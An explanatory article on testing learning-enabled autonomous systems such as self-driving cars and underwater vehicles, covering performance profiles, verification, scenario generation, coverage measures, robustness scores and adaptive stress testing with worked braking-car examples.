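# Probing learning-enabled autonomous systems to find where they fail

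## What is a learning-enabled autonomous system, and what is its performance profile?

A learning-enabled autonomous system is a machine that acts without continuous human direction and has at least one component learned from data. Self-driving cars, delivery drones, survey vessels and warehouse robots can all be such systems. The learned component is usually a neural network, a function with thousands to billions of adjustable numbers (its parameters) that an algorithm has tuned on examples. Engineers use learned components for tasks like recognising a pedestrian in an image, because nobody knows how to write down rules for doing so. Nobody has a full written account of what the learned component does, so whoever decides whether to deploy the machine has to test it to find out. Probing is the part of testing that looks for conditions in which the machine fails.

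*Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) studies two such systems. One is automatic emergency braking for a car. A perception network estimates the distance to an obstacle from front-camera images, and a second network turns that estimate and the car's speed into a braking command twenty times a second. The other system steers an aircraft as it taxies along a runway. A network estimates how far the aircraft is from the centreline and how far its heading is off from an 8-by-16-pixel wing-camera image, and an ordinary formula computes the steering from those estimates. *AquaWAM* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) simulates a small underwater vehicle with an arm that must navigate and grasp objects. Learned networks locate the target in the camera images, and another predicts how the vehicle will move and drift over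 the next two seconds under each of 128 candidate commands. The vehicle then carries out the first half second of the best one.

All three designs are modular, with separate components for perceiving, deciding and steering, and an engineer can say what each is for. In an end-to-end design, one network takes in the sensor readings and directly outputs the steering angle or the thrust. *A Mapping of Assurance Techniques for Learning Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Ellis, Wigness and Fiondella, 2023) covers only modular vehicles, partly because they were then more common in industry and government and partly because a human can see what each component is responsible for. The design also affects what a tester can choose as the system under test, which is the thing whose behaviour they measure. In a modular car this may be the pedestrian detector alone or the whole car, but an end-to-end car has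 few parts that can be tested separately.

How much a design choice affects performance can depend heavily on the conditions. In *UnderwaterVLA*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) ran a real underwater vehicle in a tank with two controllers, one split into a planning model and an executing model, the other a single end-to-end model. Both did well in clear, well-lit water, so tests in those conditions alone would have rated them equal. The researchers then dimmed the lights and stirred in fine powder until the water was 36 times as cloudy. The end-to-end model lost sight of its target, kept repeating its last "forward" command and overshot the goal, while the split design stopped at a safe distance. This result covers only two models in one tank and doesn't show that end-to-end control is worse in general. In *Towards End to End Motion Planning and Execution for Autonomous Underwater Vehicles*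 (2026), a policy learned from raw sensor data produced paths within 4% of the length of a conventional planner's in familiar areas and within 6% in new ones, and added sensor noise did not change its success rate.

### A braking car and its profile

Consider an invented car that drives at speed v (in metres per second) and detects a pedestrian ahead at range r (in metres). It reacts after 0.5 s and then brakes at 7 m/s². It covers 0.5v metres while reacting and v²/(2 × 7) = v²/14 metres while braking, so it stops in time if

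r ≥ 0.5v + v²/14.

At 14 m/s, about 50 km/h, the car needs 7 + 14 = 21 m to stop. At twice the speed it needs 70 m, more than three times as much. Its margin is r minus the distance it needs, and a negative margin means a collision.

This formula is school physics and hardly needs testing. The uncertain quantity is r. The range at which a learned detector picks out a pedestrian depends on fog, darkness, clothing and whatever its training images happened to contain, and only measurement will tell how. Suppose that measurement gives 60 m in clear air and 30 m in fog. The margins are then:

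| Speed | Clear air (r = 60 m) | Fog (r = 30 m) |
|---|---|---|
| 14 m/s | +39.0 m | +9.0 m |
| 20 m/s | +21.4 m | −8.6 m |

The car hits the pedestrian at 20 m/s in fog, but the average of the four is +15.2 m, so someone who saw only the average would think the car had plenty of room to spare.

The table is a small performance profile: the system's performance as a function of its operating conditions. An operating condition is any property of the environment or the task that can affect performance, here speed and visibility. Write c for one combination of conditions and P(c) for the performance there. Since repeated runs under the same conditions differ, P(c) is usually an average or a success rate over many runs at c. A single test score is then a weighted sum,

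score = Σ w(c) P(c),

where w(c) is the share of test cases with conditions c. The weights come from whoever assembled the test set. In use the weights are different, and engineers call the real ones the operational profile. If one test case in a hundred combines 20 m/s with fog, the invented car passes 99% of its tests. On a coastal road where one encounter in ten is like that, it stops in time in 90%. The car is the same and so is its profile; only the weights have changed. Ellis and colleagues make the general point when they warn that accuracy on a test set can be overconfident, because it assumes that most future data will resemble the data already collected.

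Real measurements show the same thing. *Beyond Aesthetics* (2026) sorts real underwater images by measured turbidity (cloudiness) and scores several networks on outlining the objects in them. Accuracy fell as turbidity rose, in much the same way for every network, although their overall scores differed. Training on cloudier images improved results in cloudy water, but adding the most turbid ones made the networks worse on clear images, so more data did not improve the whole profile. The validation set had only 8 scenes, so the direction of the effect is more reliable than its exact size.

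In Zhu and colleagues' simulations, a single condition makes a similar difference. Their vehicle succeeds in 72.6% of trials on average, but in 61.6% when the sonar that measures its speed fails partway through. The average depends heavily on the choice of tasks. Grasping makes up 12 of the 20 tasks and 480 of the 700 trials, while tracking makes up one task and 20 trials, so very poor tracking would barely lower the average.

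A performance profile also needs to state which operating conditions it covers. The conditions in which a system is meant to work are its operational design domain, and a score means little unless the reader knows which part of that domain it covers. Published work often omits this information. For example, *LARD 2.0* (2026) observes that studies of camera-based aircraft landing rarely describe their operational design domain in detail.

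### Why test from outside when one could prove?

Filling in a profile by running the system is black-box testing. The tester sets the inputs and watches the outputs, without needing to know what happens in between. Formal verification instead uses a mathematical model of the system and tries to prove that no permitted input leads to a violation. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) explains how the two differ in what they can establish. A single run that ends in a violation shows that the system can fail. Runs without violations add confidence, but proving by sampling alone that failures are absent could take a prohibitive or even infinite number of runs. A formal proof would rule out violations for all permitted inputs, but only in the model.

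In such a proof for a neural network, the verifier typically takes a whole box of inputs, such as every image that differs from a given one by at most a small amount per pixel, and computes for each layer a region certain to contain every value the layer can produce. If the final region contains no forbidden output, the property holds for the entire box. If it does contain one, the result is inconclusive, because the computed region is larger than the true set of outputs. The verifier then splits the problem into smaller pieces and checks each one, and the number of pieces can grow very fast.

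These methods have improved. Corso and colleagues wrote that networks with millions of parameters were generally too large for them. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on problems ranging from collision-avoidance networks with 13,000 parameters and five inputs to an image classifier with 138 million parameters. Each problem still concerns a stated property of one or more networks, such as whether a classifier's output stays the same under small changes to one image. Whether a car will hit anyone is a much bigger question, and Ladner and colleagues call even verifying networks an open problem.

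Akinwande and colleagues show how much work it takes to extend verification from a network to a closed loop, in which each braking command changes what the camera records next. No formula describes a camera looking at a street, so they replace it with a network that generates an image for any given distance. They divide the starting distances and speeds into 10,000 cells and try to prove or refute safety in each over 238 time steps. Errors build up because the region computed at one step is the starting point for the next. With greyscale images of 32 by 32 pixels, they proved 6,536 cells safe and found that the other 3,464 contained a failure, whereas the best earlier method had left 38% undecided. In many of the cells with failures, the vehicle starts too fast and too close for any brake to stop it in time. The work took 1,043 hours on a high-end graphics processor, about 880 of them on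 the last fifth of the cells.

Two details of that study count against proof as a general answer. First, the more accurate perception network was harder to verify. A simple network allowed proofs for 120 cells in about ten processor-hours, while a larger one that reads distances more than twice as accurately allowed proofs for only 10 cells. Second, the guarantee holds for the car with the image-drawing network in place of its camera, and Akinwande and colleagues state that no formal result connects that system to the car with a real camera.

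Each added condition multiplies the number of combinations to test. With ten settings per condition, two conditions give a hundred combinations and ten conditions give ten billion. He, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems*, name this exponential growth and the rarity of failures as the two main obstacles. They know of no proof that a self-driving car will never crash in real traffic, and they propose proving an upper limit on the failure rate instead. Ellis and colleagues conclude that methods that use a system's internals suit single components, while black-box methods are often better for whole systems. The two can also be combined. In the braking study, plain random simulation found most of the failing runs before any proof began, and the textbook *Algorithms for Validation*, by Kochenderfer, Katz and colleagues, teaches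 sampling and formal methods within one framework.

### Three tasks for a tester

Corso and colleagues divide black-box safety validation into three tasks, which are easier to distinguish with some notation. Let x be everything that varies from run to run, such as the weather, the movements of other road users and sensor noise. x may be a sequence of disturbances over time. Let f(x) be the resulting course of events and ψ the requirement, so that f(x) ∉ ψ means the run violates the requirement. Let p(x) be the disturbance model, a probability distribution over the possible values of x.

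Falsification looks for any violation at all:

find x such that f(x) ∉ ψ.

Most-likely-failure analysis looks for the violation that the disturbance model makes most probable:

maximise p(x) subject to f(x) ∉ ψ.

Failure probability estimation looks for the expected share of failures when x follows p:

P(fail) = E[1{f(x) ∉ ψ}],

where the term inside the expectation equals 1 for a run that fails and 0 for one that does not.

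Suppose now that the invented car's detection range r at 14 m/s in fog varies between encounters, following a normal distribution with mean 30 m and standard deviation 4.5 m. A falsifier that returns r = 5 m has found a failure, since the car needs 21 m, but a range that short would almost never occur. The most likely failure lies just below 21 m, because the probability density rises with r up to 30 m. The failure probability is the chance that r falls below 21 m, which is about 2.3%. The car would therefore collide in roughly one encounter out of 44, even though the table shows a margin of +9 m. At 20 m/s, where the car needs 38.6 m, the same calculation gives a failure probability of 97%.

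Falsification needs no disturbance model, so it is useful early, while engineers can still change the design. The results of the other tasks are only as accurate as p. If the standard deviation in the example were really 6 m, the failure probability at 14 m/s would be 6.7%, nearly three times the first figure, with no change to the car. In falsification, one counterexample gives little information about other failures, and *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) notes that common methods usually cover a limited portion of the possible failures. When failures are rare, random trials may find none, so testers use search methods that steer towards small margins.

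The form of the requirement also affects whether a test can refute it. "The car never hits a pedestrian" is a safety property, so a single recorded collision refutes it. No finite run can refute "The car eventually reaches its destination", because the car could still arrive later, so that requirement needs a time limit to be testable.

### Where probing fits in the engineering of a system

Ellis and colleagues place the available techniques on the V-model, a standard picture of systems engineering that runs down from requirements to component design, then back up through integration and testing to operation. They group the techniques into three phases. During development, engineers can build safety into the learning itself, have the system estimate its own uncertainty, penalise dangerous mistakes more heavily than harmless ones (braking for nothing is less harmful than missing a pedestrian),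 or apply formal methods. During acquisition, a buyer or authority evaluates a finished system or component using standards, software testing, performance metrics and automated searches for revealing test cases. Probing belongs mainly to this phase. During sustainment, when the system is in service, monitors check its behaviour against the specification, and resilience techniques help it continue after a fault, for instance by navigating from wheel measurements when the camera is unreliable.

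Ellis and colleagues conclude from the number of references in each part of their survey that most research has focused on development, and that acquisition and sustainment need more. Counting references is a rough measure, and they call the mapping preliminary. It is still useful for identifying which phase a test result belongs to and whether the result concerns a learned component, a conventional one or the whole system. For example, a detector's accuracy is a result for a learned component and is not yet evidence of how the whole car performs.

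Evidence from any phase can go into an assurance case, a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. An assurance claim is a statement the argument has to support, for example that the car stops in time in at least 97% of encounters with pedestrians in fog at 14 m/s. *ACCESS* (2024), which develops an assurance case for an autonomous underwater vehicle, calls a structured case vital for communicating the evidence of safe operation to non-specialists, especially where software controls the vehicle's behaviour.

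## How are operating conditions and performance turned into numbers?

An operational design domain usually starts as a sentence, such as "town and suburban roads, by day or night, without snow". Before a computer can search it, the tester has to choose parameters, which are numbers or categories that a simulator or a test crew can set. The tester then has to give each parameter a range and the whole set a disturbance model, which gives the probability of the values. For the invented braking car, the parameters might be speed from 5 to 20 m/s, visibility from 50 to 2,000 m, the brightness of the pedestrian's clothing and the distance at which the pedestrian steps off the kerb.

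Choosing the ranges takes judgement. If speed stops at 15 m/s, no test will reveal the collision in fog at 20 m/s. But a range can also be too wide. Only elite sprinters can run at 12 m/s, so if the range for pedestrians goes that high, a search will return many unrealistic collisions that the engineers will rightly ignore.

Corso and colleagues explain that a disturbance model can come from experts or recorded data, and that the probability of a disturbance may depend on the situation at that moment. Testers often treat conditions as independent, which is convenient but can be badly wrong. For example, if 5% of encounters happen in fog and 20% happen at 20 m/s, multiplying the two gives 1% for the dangerous combination of fog and that speed. But if the car slows down in fog, so that only 2% of foggy encounters happen at 20 m/s, the true share is 0.1%, a tenth of the estimate.

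Some conditions also change during a run. If sensor noise takes a new value twenty times a second, a ten-second run has 200 noise values, and the number of possible sequences grows exponentially with the length of the run. A tester can replace these values with one noise level for the whole run. This makes the space small enough to search, but it excludes failures that require a burst of noise at a particular moment.

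### Scenarios as programs

Ranges alone can produce nonsense. Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Scenic*, give the example of placing twelve cars at random: some will face sideways or backwards, and some will overlap in ways that are physically impossible. Their answer is Scenic, a programming language in which each program defines a probability distribution over scenes and over what the road users in them do. The line

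`Car offset by (Range(-10, 10), Range(20, 40))`

places a car 20 to 40 m ahead of the camera and up to 10 m to either side. The car faces along the road unless the program sets another direction, because the language's road library makes that the default. The tester can add hard constraints, which every scene must satisfy, and soft ones, which most scenes must satisfy. About twenty lines are enough to describe bumper-to-bumper traffic.

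A Scenic program can be as general as "a car on the road" or as specific as one car at one exact position. A single general program can describe a whole operational design domain. Other programs fall in between, such as "a badly parked car" or a known failure with some random variation around it. Rare conditions are no harder to generate than common ones. Fremont and colleagues wrote a scenario in which one car partly hides another, and a detector trained on images from random driving in a video game did significantly worse on it than on ordinary scenes.

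*ScenicRules* (Chang, Beyazit and colleagues, 2026) uses Scenic to build a benchmark for driving software. In one of its programs, two cars meet at a four-way junction. The program draws a speed of 7 to 10 m/s for the second car and a distance of 10 to 20 m at which the first car starts to brake for anything nearby. The program fixes the kind of encounter, and a search algorithm can then vary the numbers.

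### Scenarios from logs and crash records

Testers still have to decide which encounters to write programs for. One option is to take them from driving logs, replaying a recorded stretch of traffic with the system under test in place of the original driver. The traffic is realistic because it was recorded, but the other vehicles follow their recorded paths and don't react to what the system does. Most recorded driving is also uneventful, and Chang and colleagues consider large collections of it incomplete or inefficient for verification.

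Crash records cover only the eventful part of driving. Chang and colleagues took 27 scenarios from the collision reports that California's Department of Motor Vehicles publishes on autonomous cars. A language model turned a one-paragraph summary of each report into a Scenic program in about 30 seconds, and most programs needed only small manual corrections.

*Scenario Generation for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems Using Real-World Failure Records* (Parashar and Fan, 2026) also uses crash records to decide which kinds of scenario to test. It starts from 2,295 crashes of automated vehicles recorded by the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration. Removing those with a redacted description leaves 1,911. Keeping only crashes in which both vehicles were going straight or turning, which the simulator can easily reproduce, leaves 235. Each of these crashes belongs to a template, which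 is a combination of road type, the movements of the two vehicles and whether there was a work zone. Only 14 of the 25 possible templates occur in the data. One template, with both vehicles going straight through a junction and no work zone, accounts for 104 of the 235 crashes.

A clustering algorithm sorts the crashes into 20 groups by template and by the wording of the description, and a language model produces one scenario per group in three steps:

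1. It rewrites the description, dropping irrelevant details and changing events that the simulator can't reproduce.
2. It converts the new description into a map, starting positions, target speeds and a behaviour for the other driver, such as sudden braking.
3. After a trial run, it adjusts the numbers to bring the two vehicles closer together.

Seventeen of the 20 scenarios matched their template completely. Four of the 20 ended in a collision on the first run. In 14 of the other 16, one round of adjustment reduced the smallest gap between the vehicles, often by more than half.

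The method saves a lot of manual work, but its scenarios are only loosely tied to real crashes. For one group, the records contained no usable account of the incident, so the language model made one up. Parashar and Fan tested a simple rule-based driver, so their results show that the method can produce difficult scenarios, but not how a learned driver would handle them.

### Which combinations to run

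Once the parameters are fixed, testers run a small selection of the possible combinations and try to spread it well, because running them all would take too long. Ten conditions at five levels each give 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625 combinations, which would take about 18.6 years at one minute per run. Even then, five levels is coarse, since a speed range of 5 to 20 m/s would be tested only every 3.75 m/s.

Latin hypercube sampling is a common way to do this. For 100 tests, the tester divides each parameter's range into 100 equal intervals and arranges the tests so that every interval of every parameter contains exactly one. This works for any number of parameters and covers each parameter's whole range, but it can miss combinations of values. For example, a design for speed and visibility could happen to pair the lowest speed with the worst visibility, and so on up to the highest speed in the clearest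 air, so the car would never drive fast in fog. To make such gaps less likely, testers usually generate several designs and keep the one whose points are furthest apart.

A Sobol sequence also avoids such bad luck, by using a fixed list of points, each placed in a gap that the earlier ones left. In one dimension it may begin 1/2, 1/4, 3/4, 1/8, 5/8. In two dimensions, if the list starts at the origin, each cell of a 4-by-4 grid contains exactly one of the first 16 points, as does each cell of a 2-by-8 or 16-by-1 grid. The tester can extend the list later and still use the tests already run. In ten dimensions, this evenness requires far more points. If each of ten conditions is simply "low" or "high", there are 1,024 combinations, so any 100 tests must miss at least 924 of them.

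Corso and colleagues describe two measures of how well a set of tests fills the space. Dispersion is the radius of the largest ball that fits into the space without containing a test. Star discrepancy is the largest difference, over all regions, between a region's share of the space and its share of the tests. For example, a region that makes up 10% of the space but holds 25% of the tests has a difference of 0.15. Both measures treat every part of the space as equally important, regardless of how often the conditions there occur in use or whether performance there is flat or close to a sharp drop. Dispersion also depends on units, because someone has to decide how many metres of visibility count as equal to 1 m/s of speed.

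Pairwise testing starts from combinations instead of distances. It requires that for any two conditions, every pair of their levels appears together in at least one test. Take three conditions with two levels each:

| Test | Light | Road | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | day | dry | low |
| 2 | day | wet | high |
| 3 | night | dry | high |
| 4 | night | wet | low |

These four tests cover every pair of conditions, such as night with a wet road and a wet road with high speed, whereas testing every combination would take eight. But no test combines night, a wet road and high speed, so the set will miss a failure that occurs only when all three coincide.

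With ten conditions at five levels each, any two conditions have 25 pairs of levels, and each test covers only one of those pairs, so at least 25 tests are necessary. The minimum for ten conditions is somewhat higher, because 25 tests can cover all pairs for at most six five-level conditions. NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, notes that the size of the smallest set is generally unknown. Covering every pair still takes only a few dozen tests, compared with nearly ten million for every combination.

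How many conditions must coincide before a system fails is an empirical question. According to NIST, all or nearly all failures in the systems studied involve no more than six factors, so it recommends testing all combinations of five to seven factors for high assurance. For six factors with five levels each, that takes at least 5⁶ = 15,625 tests, or about eleven days at one minute per test. This is feasible in simulation but impractical on a test track. The six-factor limit is an observation about past failures, and no theorem guarantees that it holds for neural networks.

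Chang and colleagues select scenarios similarly. With up to three other road users, their generator can produce over a million combinations of road-user type, position and manoeuvre. For the version with two other cars and one pedestrian, they describe each scenario by seven attributes and repeatedly pick the one that differs most from those already picked. After 100 picks out of 3,232, every scenario left out differs from some chosen one in at most two attributes. But two attributes can matter a great deal, since changing them is enough to replace a car ahead going straight with an oncoming car turning left across the lane.

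The same counting works for existing data. In *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, Cody, Lanus and colleagues (2022) used it on images of handwritten digits to choose test sets that stress a learned model.

### Why neuron coverage lost credit

All of these measures look at the inputs. Software engineers have long used a measure of the inside of a program as well: code coverage, the share of its lines that the tests have executed. For a neural network it is nearly useless, because almost any image makes the computer run the same lines of arithmetic. *DeepXplore* (2017) proposed neuron coverage instead. A neuron is one of the network's small computing units, and its output depends on the input. Neuron coverage is

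number of neurons whose output exceeds a threshold t in at least one test ÷ number of neurons.

The measure at least distinguishes between test sets. *DeepXplore* reports that a standard set of 10,000 digit images activated 57.7%, 76.4% and 83.6% of the neurons in three networks. Researchers hoped that tests that activate more neurons would uncover more faults.

In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) tested whether sets of images with higher neuron coverage, meaning that they activate more of a network's neurons, also contain more images that the network gets wrong. They took two standard methods for altering an image slightly to make a network fail and added a term that rewards activating more neurons. They then generated 2,095 test sets, over 200,000 images in all, for eight networks, two of which predict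 steering angles from a car's front camera. Only 2 of 64 results showed a strong positive correlation between coverage and failures, and 33 showed a negative one. Sets with higher coverage also tended to contain images that were less natural.

These faults are responses to small, deliberate changes in pixels, so the experiment doesn't show whether coverage helps find the failures that weather and traffic cause. Harel-Canada and colleagues don't call the measure useless, but they warn against using it as a goal when generating tests. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity (2021)* compared several coverage measures with the number of faults that test sets revealed and found a weak relationship at best.

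Later designs have problems too. *Revisiting “Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing”* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2026) examines a leading one from 2023, which measures how widely the neurons' outputs vary and how they vary together. Suppose two tests give outputs of +10 and −10 for one neuron. The variance is 100. Adding two tests with outputs of +5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5, even though no test has been removed. To avoid this, the measure ignores any test that would lower its value, but then the order of the tests matters. If +5 and −5 come first, all four tests count and the result is 62.5. If they come last, they are ignored and the result is 100. In the paper's experiments, changing the order lowered the value by up to 10.42%. The measure also has no upper limit, so a tester can't use it to decide when to stop.

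### Scoring a run

A search also needs a score for each run. "Collision" or "no collision" is too crude, because safe runs give a search algorithm no guidance unless their scores show which ones came close to a crash.

Signal temporal logic is a formal language for requirements on quantities that change over time. It combines comparisons, such as "distance greater than 2 m", with words like "and", "not", "always" and "eventually", and it can set time limits. Each requirement has a rule for computing its robustness value, which measures how much a run satisfied or violated the requirement. For a comparison, the value is the margin. For "always", it is the smallest margin over the run, and for "eventually", it is the largest.

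For the requirement "distance always above 2 m", a run with measured distances of 12, 7, 3.5 and 4 m has margins of 10, 5, 1.5 and 2 m. The robustness value is the smallest margin, so this run satisfied the requirement with 1.5 m to spare. If the third distance had been 1.2 m, the value would have been −0.8, a violation. The calculation uses only the four measurements, so the value is too high if the car came closer than 3.5 m between two of them.

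Requirements that involve several quantities take more care to turn into a number. In an aviation example from Corso and colleagues, two aircraft must never be within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically at the same time. Either separation is enough for safety, so the value at each moment is the larger of the two margins. At 480 feet horizontally and 90 feet vertically, the margins are −20 and −10, and the value is −10. If each margin is divided by its limit, they become −0.04 and −0.10, and the horizontal margin determines the value instead. Corso and colleagues warn that quantities with large numbers can dominate the result, and that rescaling them requires knowing their ranges in advance.

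The smallest margin also depends on a single moment. Suppose a car comes 0.5 m too close to another car once in one run, and 0.2 m too close at five separate moments in a second run. The second run is better if each run is scored by its worst moment (0.2 m against 0.5 m), but the first is better if the violations are summed (0.5 m against 1.0 m). Chang and colleagues offer both versions of their clearance rule for this reason.

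Distance alone is a poor measure of danger, since 20 m is comfortable at walking pace and frightening on a motorway. Time to collision is the gap divided by the speed at which it is closing, in other words the time left if nobody changes speed. The deceleration needed to avoid a collision goes one step further. For a car at speed v that is a distance d from a stationary obstacle and reacts after t seconds, it is

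a = v² / (2(d − vt)).

For a vehicle ahead that moves at constant speed, the closing speed takes the place of v. With the invented car's reaction time of 0.5 s:

| Speed | Gap | Time to collision | Deceleration needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s | 20 m | 2 s | 3.3 m/s² |
| 20 m/s | 40 m | 2 s | 6.7 m/s² |
| 28 m/s | 56 m | 2 s | 9.3 m/s² |

Time to collision is the same in all three cases. The car brakes at 7 m/s², so it stops in the first, barely stops in the second and crashes in the third. Time to collision also misses the danger when two cars travel 3 m apart at the same speed. The gap isn't shrinking, so the measure is infinite until the car in front brakes. The assumptions about the other road user matter too. In their rule for pedestrians and cyclists, Chang and colleagues assume that the pedestrian or cyclist suddenly stops while the car keeps its velocity.

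Real driving has many requirements, and sometimes no action satisfies them all. Chang and colleagues describe a Waymo car that swerved into the next lane because a scooter rider had fallen in front of it. Their benchmark has 19 rules in order of priority. Each broken rule adds 2ᵐ to the score, where m is the number of rules with lower priority. In a small example with four rules, a collision adds 8 and the other three together add only 6, so no amount of tidy lane keeping can compensate for a crash. (Other tools combine scores differently, for instance in a tree, as the Range Adversarial Planning Tool does.)

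Chang and colleagues compared such an ordering with human preferences between pairs of driven paths, and the two agreed in about 81% of cases. That is close to what one can expect, since a typical individual agrees with the majority about 84% of the time. The exact wording of the rules still matters. Requiring only the car's centre, instead of the whole car, to be on the correct side of the road reversed 69 of the verdicts. Failure rates also depend on how the rules are written. A rule-based driver broke at least one rule in 76.6% of sampled runs in ordinary traffic without pedestrians, which is less alarming than it sounds because the rules also cover matters such as lane keeping.

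### When a good component makes a worse system

Suppose that two pedestrian detectors are each tested on 100 approaches to a pedestrian, with 100 camera frames per approach at 20 frames a second. Detector A misses five scattered frames in every approach, for 95% accuracy. Detector B finds the pedestrian in every frame of 98 approaches and in no frame of the other two, for 98%. B scores higher on the usual component measure, but a car using B hits two pedestrians. In a car using A, a single missed frame delays the response by a twentieth of a second, or 0.7 m of travel at 14 m/s.

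In Akinwande and colleagues' braking study, the more accurate distance network allowed only a twelfth as many safety proofs for the whole braking loop as the simpler one. A car with fewer proofs does not necessarily crash more, but choosing a network on accuracy alone would have left far less evidence of safety.

Cody, in *Enabling SE for AI with Test and Evaluation Harnesses for Learning Systems*, argues that testing on held-out data, which developers keep back from training, rests on a hidden assumption that a component that meets its own requirements will also deliver the right outcome within the full system. He proposes test software that evaluates a learned component together with information about the vehicle and its surroundings. For the detectors above, such a test could count missed frames by how close the pedestrian was and how many misses came in a row. Ellis and colleagues recommend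 different measures at each level. A whole system may be best judged by whether it completes its mission, and a learned component by how it copes with unfamiliar surroundings, how well it estimates its own uncertainty and how gracefully it fails.

### Conditions that nobody made a parameter

Euro NCAP, the European programme that rates new cars for safety, uses a standard test in which a car approaches another that is braking ahead. Parashar and Fan point out that this test varies only the speeds of the two vehicles and leaves out conditions such as work zones, which make failure much more likely. In their own tests, the rule-based driver kept a safe distance from vehicles ahead but reacted less to small obstacles and often drove into traffic cones. All four scenarios that ended in a collision on the first run contained a work zone, including one where the language model had added it by mistake.

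Coverage measures count only the parameters on the list. If cones aren't on it, a tester could run the braking template at every speed in steps of a millimetre per second and get near-perfect coverage without testing a single scene that contains cones. No search algorithm can add the missing parameter, and a more accurate simulator doesn't help unless someone adds cones to the scene.

Crash records can suggest parameters that a test's designers overlooked, but only if later filtering keeps the crashes that involve them. Parashar and Fan excluded 1,676 of their 1,911 described crashes because a vehicle was doing something other than going straight or turning. The excluded movements included reversing, so their 20 scenarios do not test how the driver responds to a car that backs out in front of it.

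## How is a failure found that ordinary testing misses?

A tester can choose all the right parameters and still miss a failure because the conditions that cause it are rare. Suppose the invented car drives at 14 m/s in light mist, where its detection range r follows a normal distribution with mean 40 m and standard deviation 5 m. The car needs 21 m to stop, which is 3.8 standard deviations below the mean, so it hits the pedestrian about once in 13,800 encounters. A tester who draws 2,000 ranges at random from this distribution has an 87% chance of seeing no collision.

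Here a formula gives the answer directly. A simulated run with hundreds of disturbances has no such formula, so the tester needs a search that uses the result of each test to choose the next test. The search can minimise the robustness value, which for the braking car is the margin, r − 21. Corso and colleagues call any score used this way a cost.

### Searching for the smallest margin

An evolutionary algorithm works on a set of tests, the population, and improves it in rounds. For the braking car, one round might go like this:

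1. **Evaluation.** The simulator runs four detection ranges, 46, 41, 37 and 33 m, and returns margins of 25, 20, 16 and 12 m.
2. **Selection.** The algorithm keeps the tests with the smallest margins, 37 and 33 m.
3. **Crossover.** It combines them into a new test, for instance their average, 35 m.
4. **Mutation.** It makes several copies with small random changes, and one of them comes out at 29 m.

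The next round starts from the new tests. After a few rounds, some tests fall below 21 m, and the search has found a collision.

Crossover is more useful when each test is a sequence of disturbances. One sequence of sensor errors might delay the first braking command, and another might release the brakes too early. Joining the first half of one to the second half of the other gives a test with both problems. Corso and colleagues describe a genetic algorithm for testing embedded controllers that combines tests by joining pieces and by averaging. It also selects tests at random, favoring those with a lower cost-function value, so it keeps some mediocre tests.

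Keeping a few mediocre tests helps because a search that accepts only improvements can get stuck. Suppose a run ends with the car 3 m from the pedestrian, and every small change to the disturbances widens the gap. A very different sequence of disturbances may cause a crash, but the search never reaches it. Simulated annealing, which changes one test at a time, deals with this by sometimes accepting a worse test. If a change widens the gap by Δ, it is accepted with probability exp(−βΔ). With β = 0.5 per metre, the search accepts a test that is 2 m worse 37% of the time and one that is 10 m worse less than 1% of the time.

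These searches are not guaranteed to find a failure. Corso and colleagues note that evolutionary algorithms rely largely on rules of thumb and have not been proven to converge, although they have worked on problems with very large input spaces, including tests of software that keeps several aircraft apart.

A search that minimises the margin also continues below 21 m unless it stops at the first collision. It ends at r = 0, where the margin is −21 m and the car doesn't detect the pedestrian at all. The probability density just under 21 m is about 6 × 10¹⁰ times higher than at 0, because 21 m lies 3.8 standard deviations from the mean and 0 lies 8, which gives a ratio of exp(8²/2 − 3.8²/2) = exp(24.78).

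Corso and colleagues' simple remedy is to change what the search minimizes once a test fails. While the run is safe, the search minimizes the margin. After a failure, it minimizes −p(x), the negative of the disturbance's probability density. The search then moves down to the most likely failure, just below 21 m, and stays there.

### Adaptive stress testing

Adaptive stress testing looks for the most likely failure by choosing disturbances one time step at a time. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer, 2020) treats this search as a Markov decision process, a standard model in which a decision-maker repeatedly chooses an action, the situation changes and a reward follows. The decision-maker is the search algorithm, or solver, its actions are the disturbances, and the car under test is part of its environment. At each step the solver picks a disturbance, such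 as a sensor error or a pedestrian's change of direction. The simulator applies it, lets the car react, and reports how probable the disturbance was and whether a failure has occurred.

The reward has three cases:

- During the run, each disturbance a earns log p(a), so improbable disturbances cost more.
- If the run reaches a failure, the final reward is 0.
- If the run ends without one, the final reward is −α − βd, where α is a large constant and d is the distance by which the run missed a failure.

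Adding logarithms is the same as multiplying probabilities, so the total for a failing run measures how probable its whole sequence of disturbances is. If α is large enough, every reasonably probable failure scores better than any safe run, and the most probable failure scores best of all. In the braking example each run has only one disturbance, the detection range. With α = 1,000 and β = 10 per metre, the totals are:

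| Detection range | Outcome | log p | Final reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 m | stops with 19 m to spare | −2.5 | −1,190 | −1,192.5 |
| 25 m | stops with 4 m to spare | −7.0 | −1,040 | −1,047.0 |
| 20.99 m | collision | −9.8 | 0 | −9.8 |
| 0 m | collision | −34.5 | 0 | −34.5 |

The distance term is optional, but it guides the solver before it has found any failure. A run at 25 m scores better than one at 40 m, although it is less probable. α must also be large enough that collisions score higher than ordinary runs. With α = 5 and no distance term, the ordinary run at 40 m would total −7.5 and score higher than both collisions, so the solver would learn to leave the car undisturbed.

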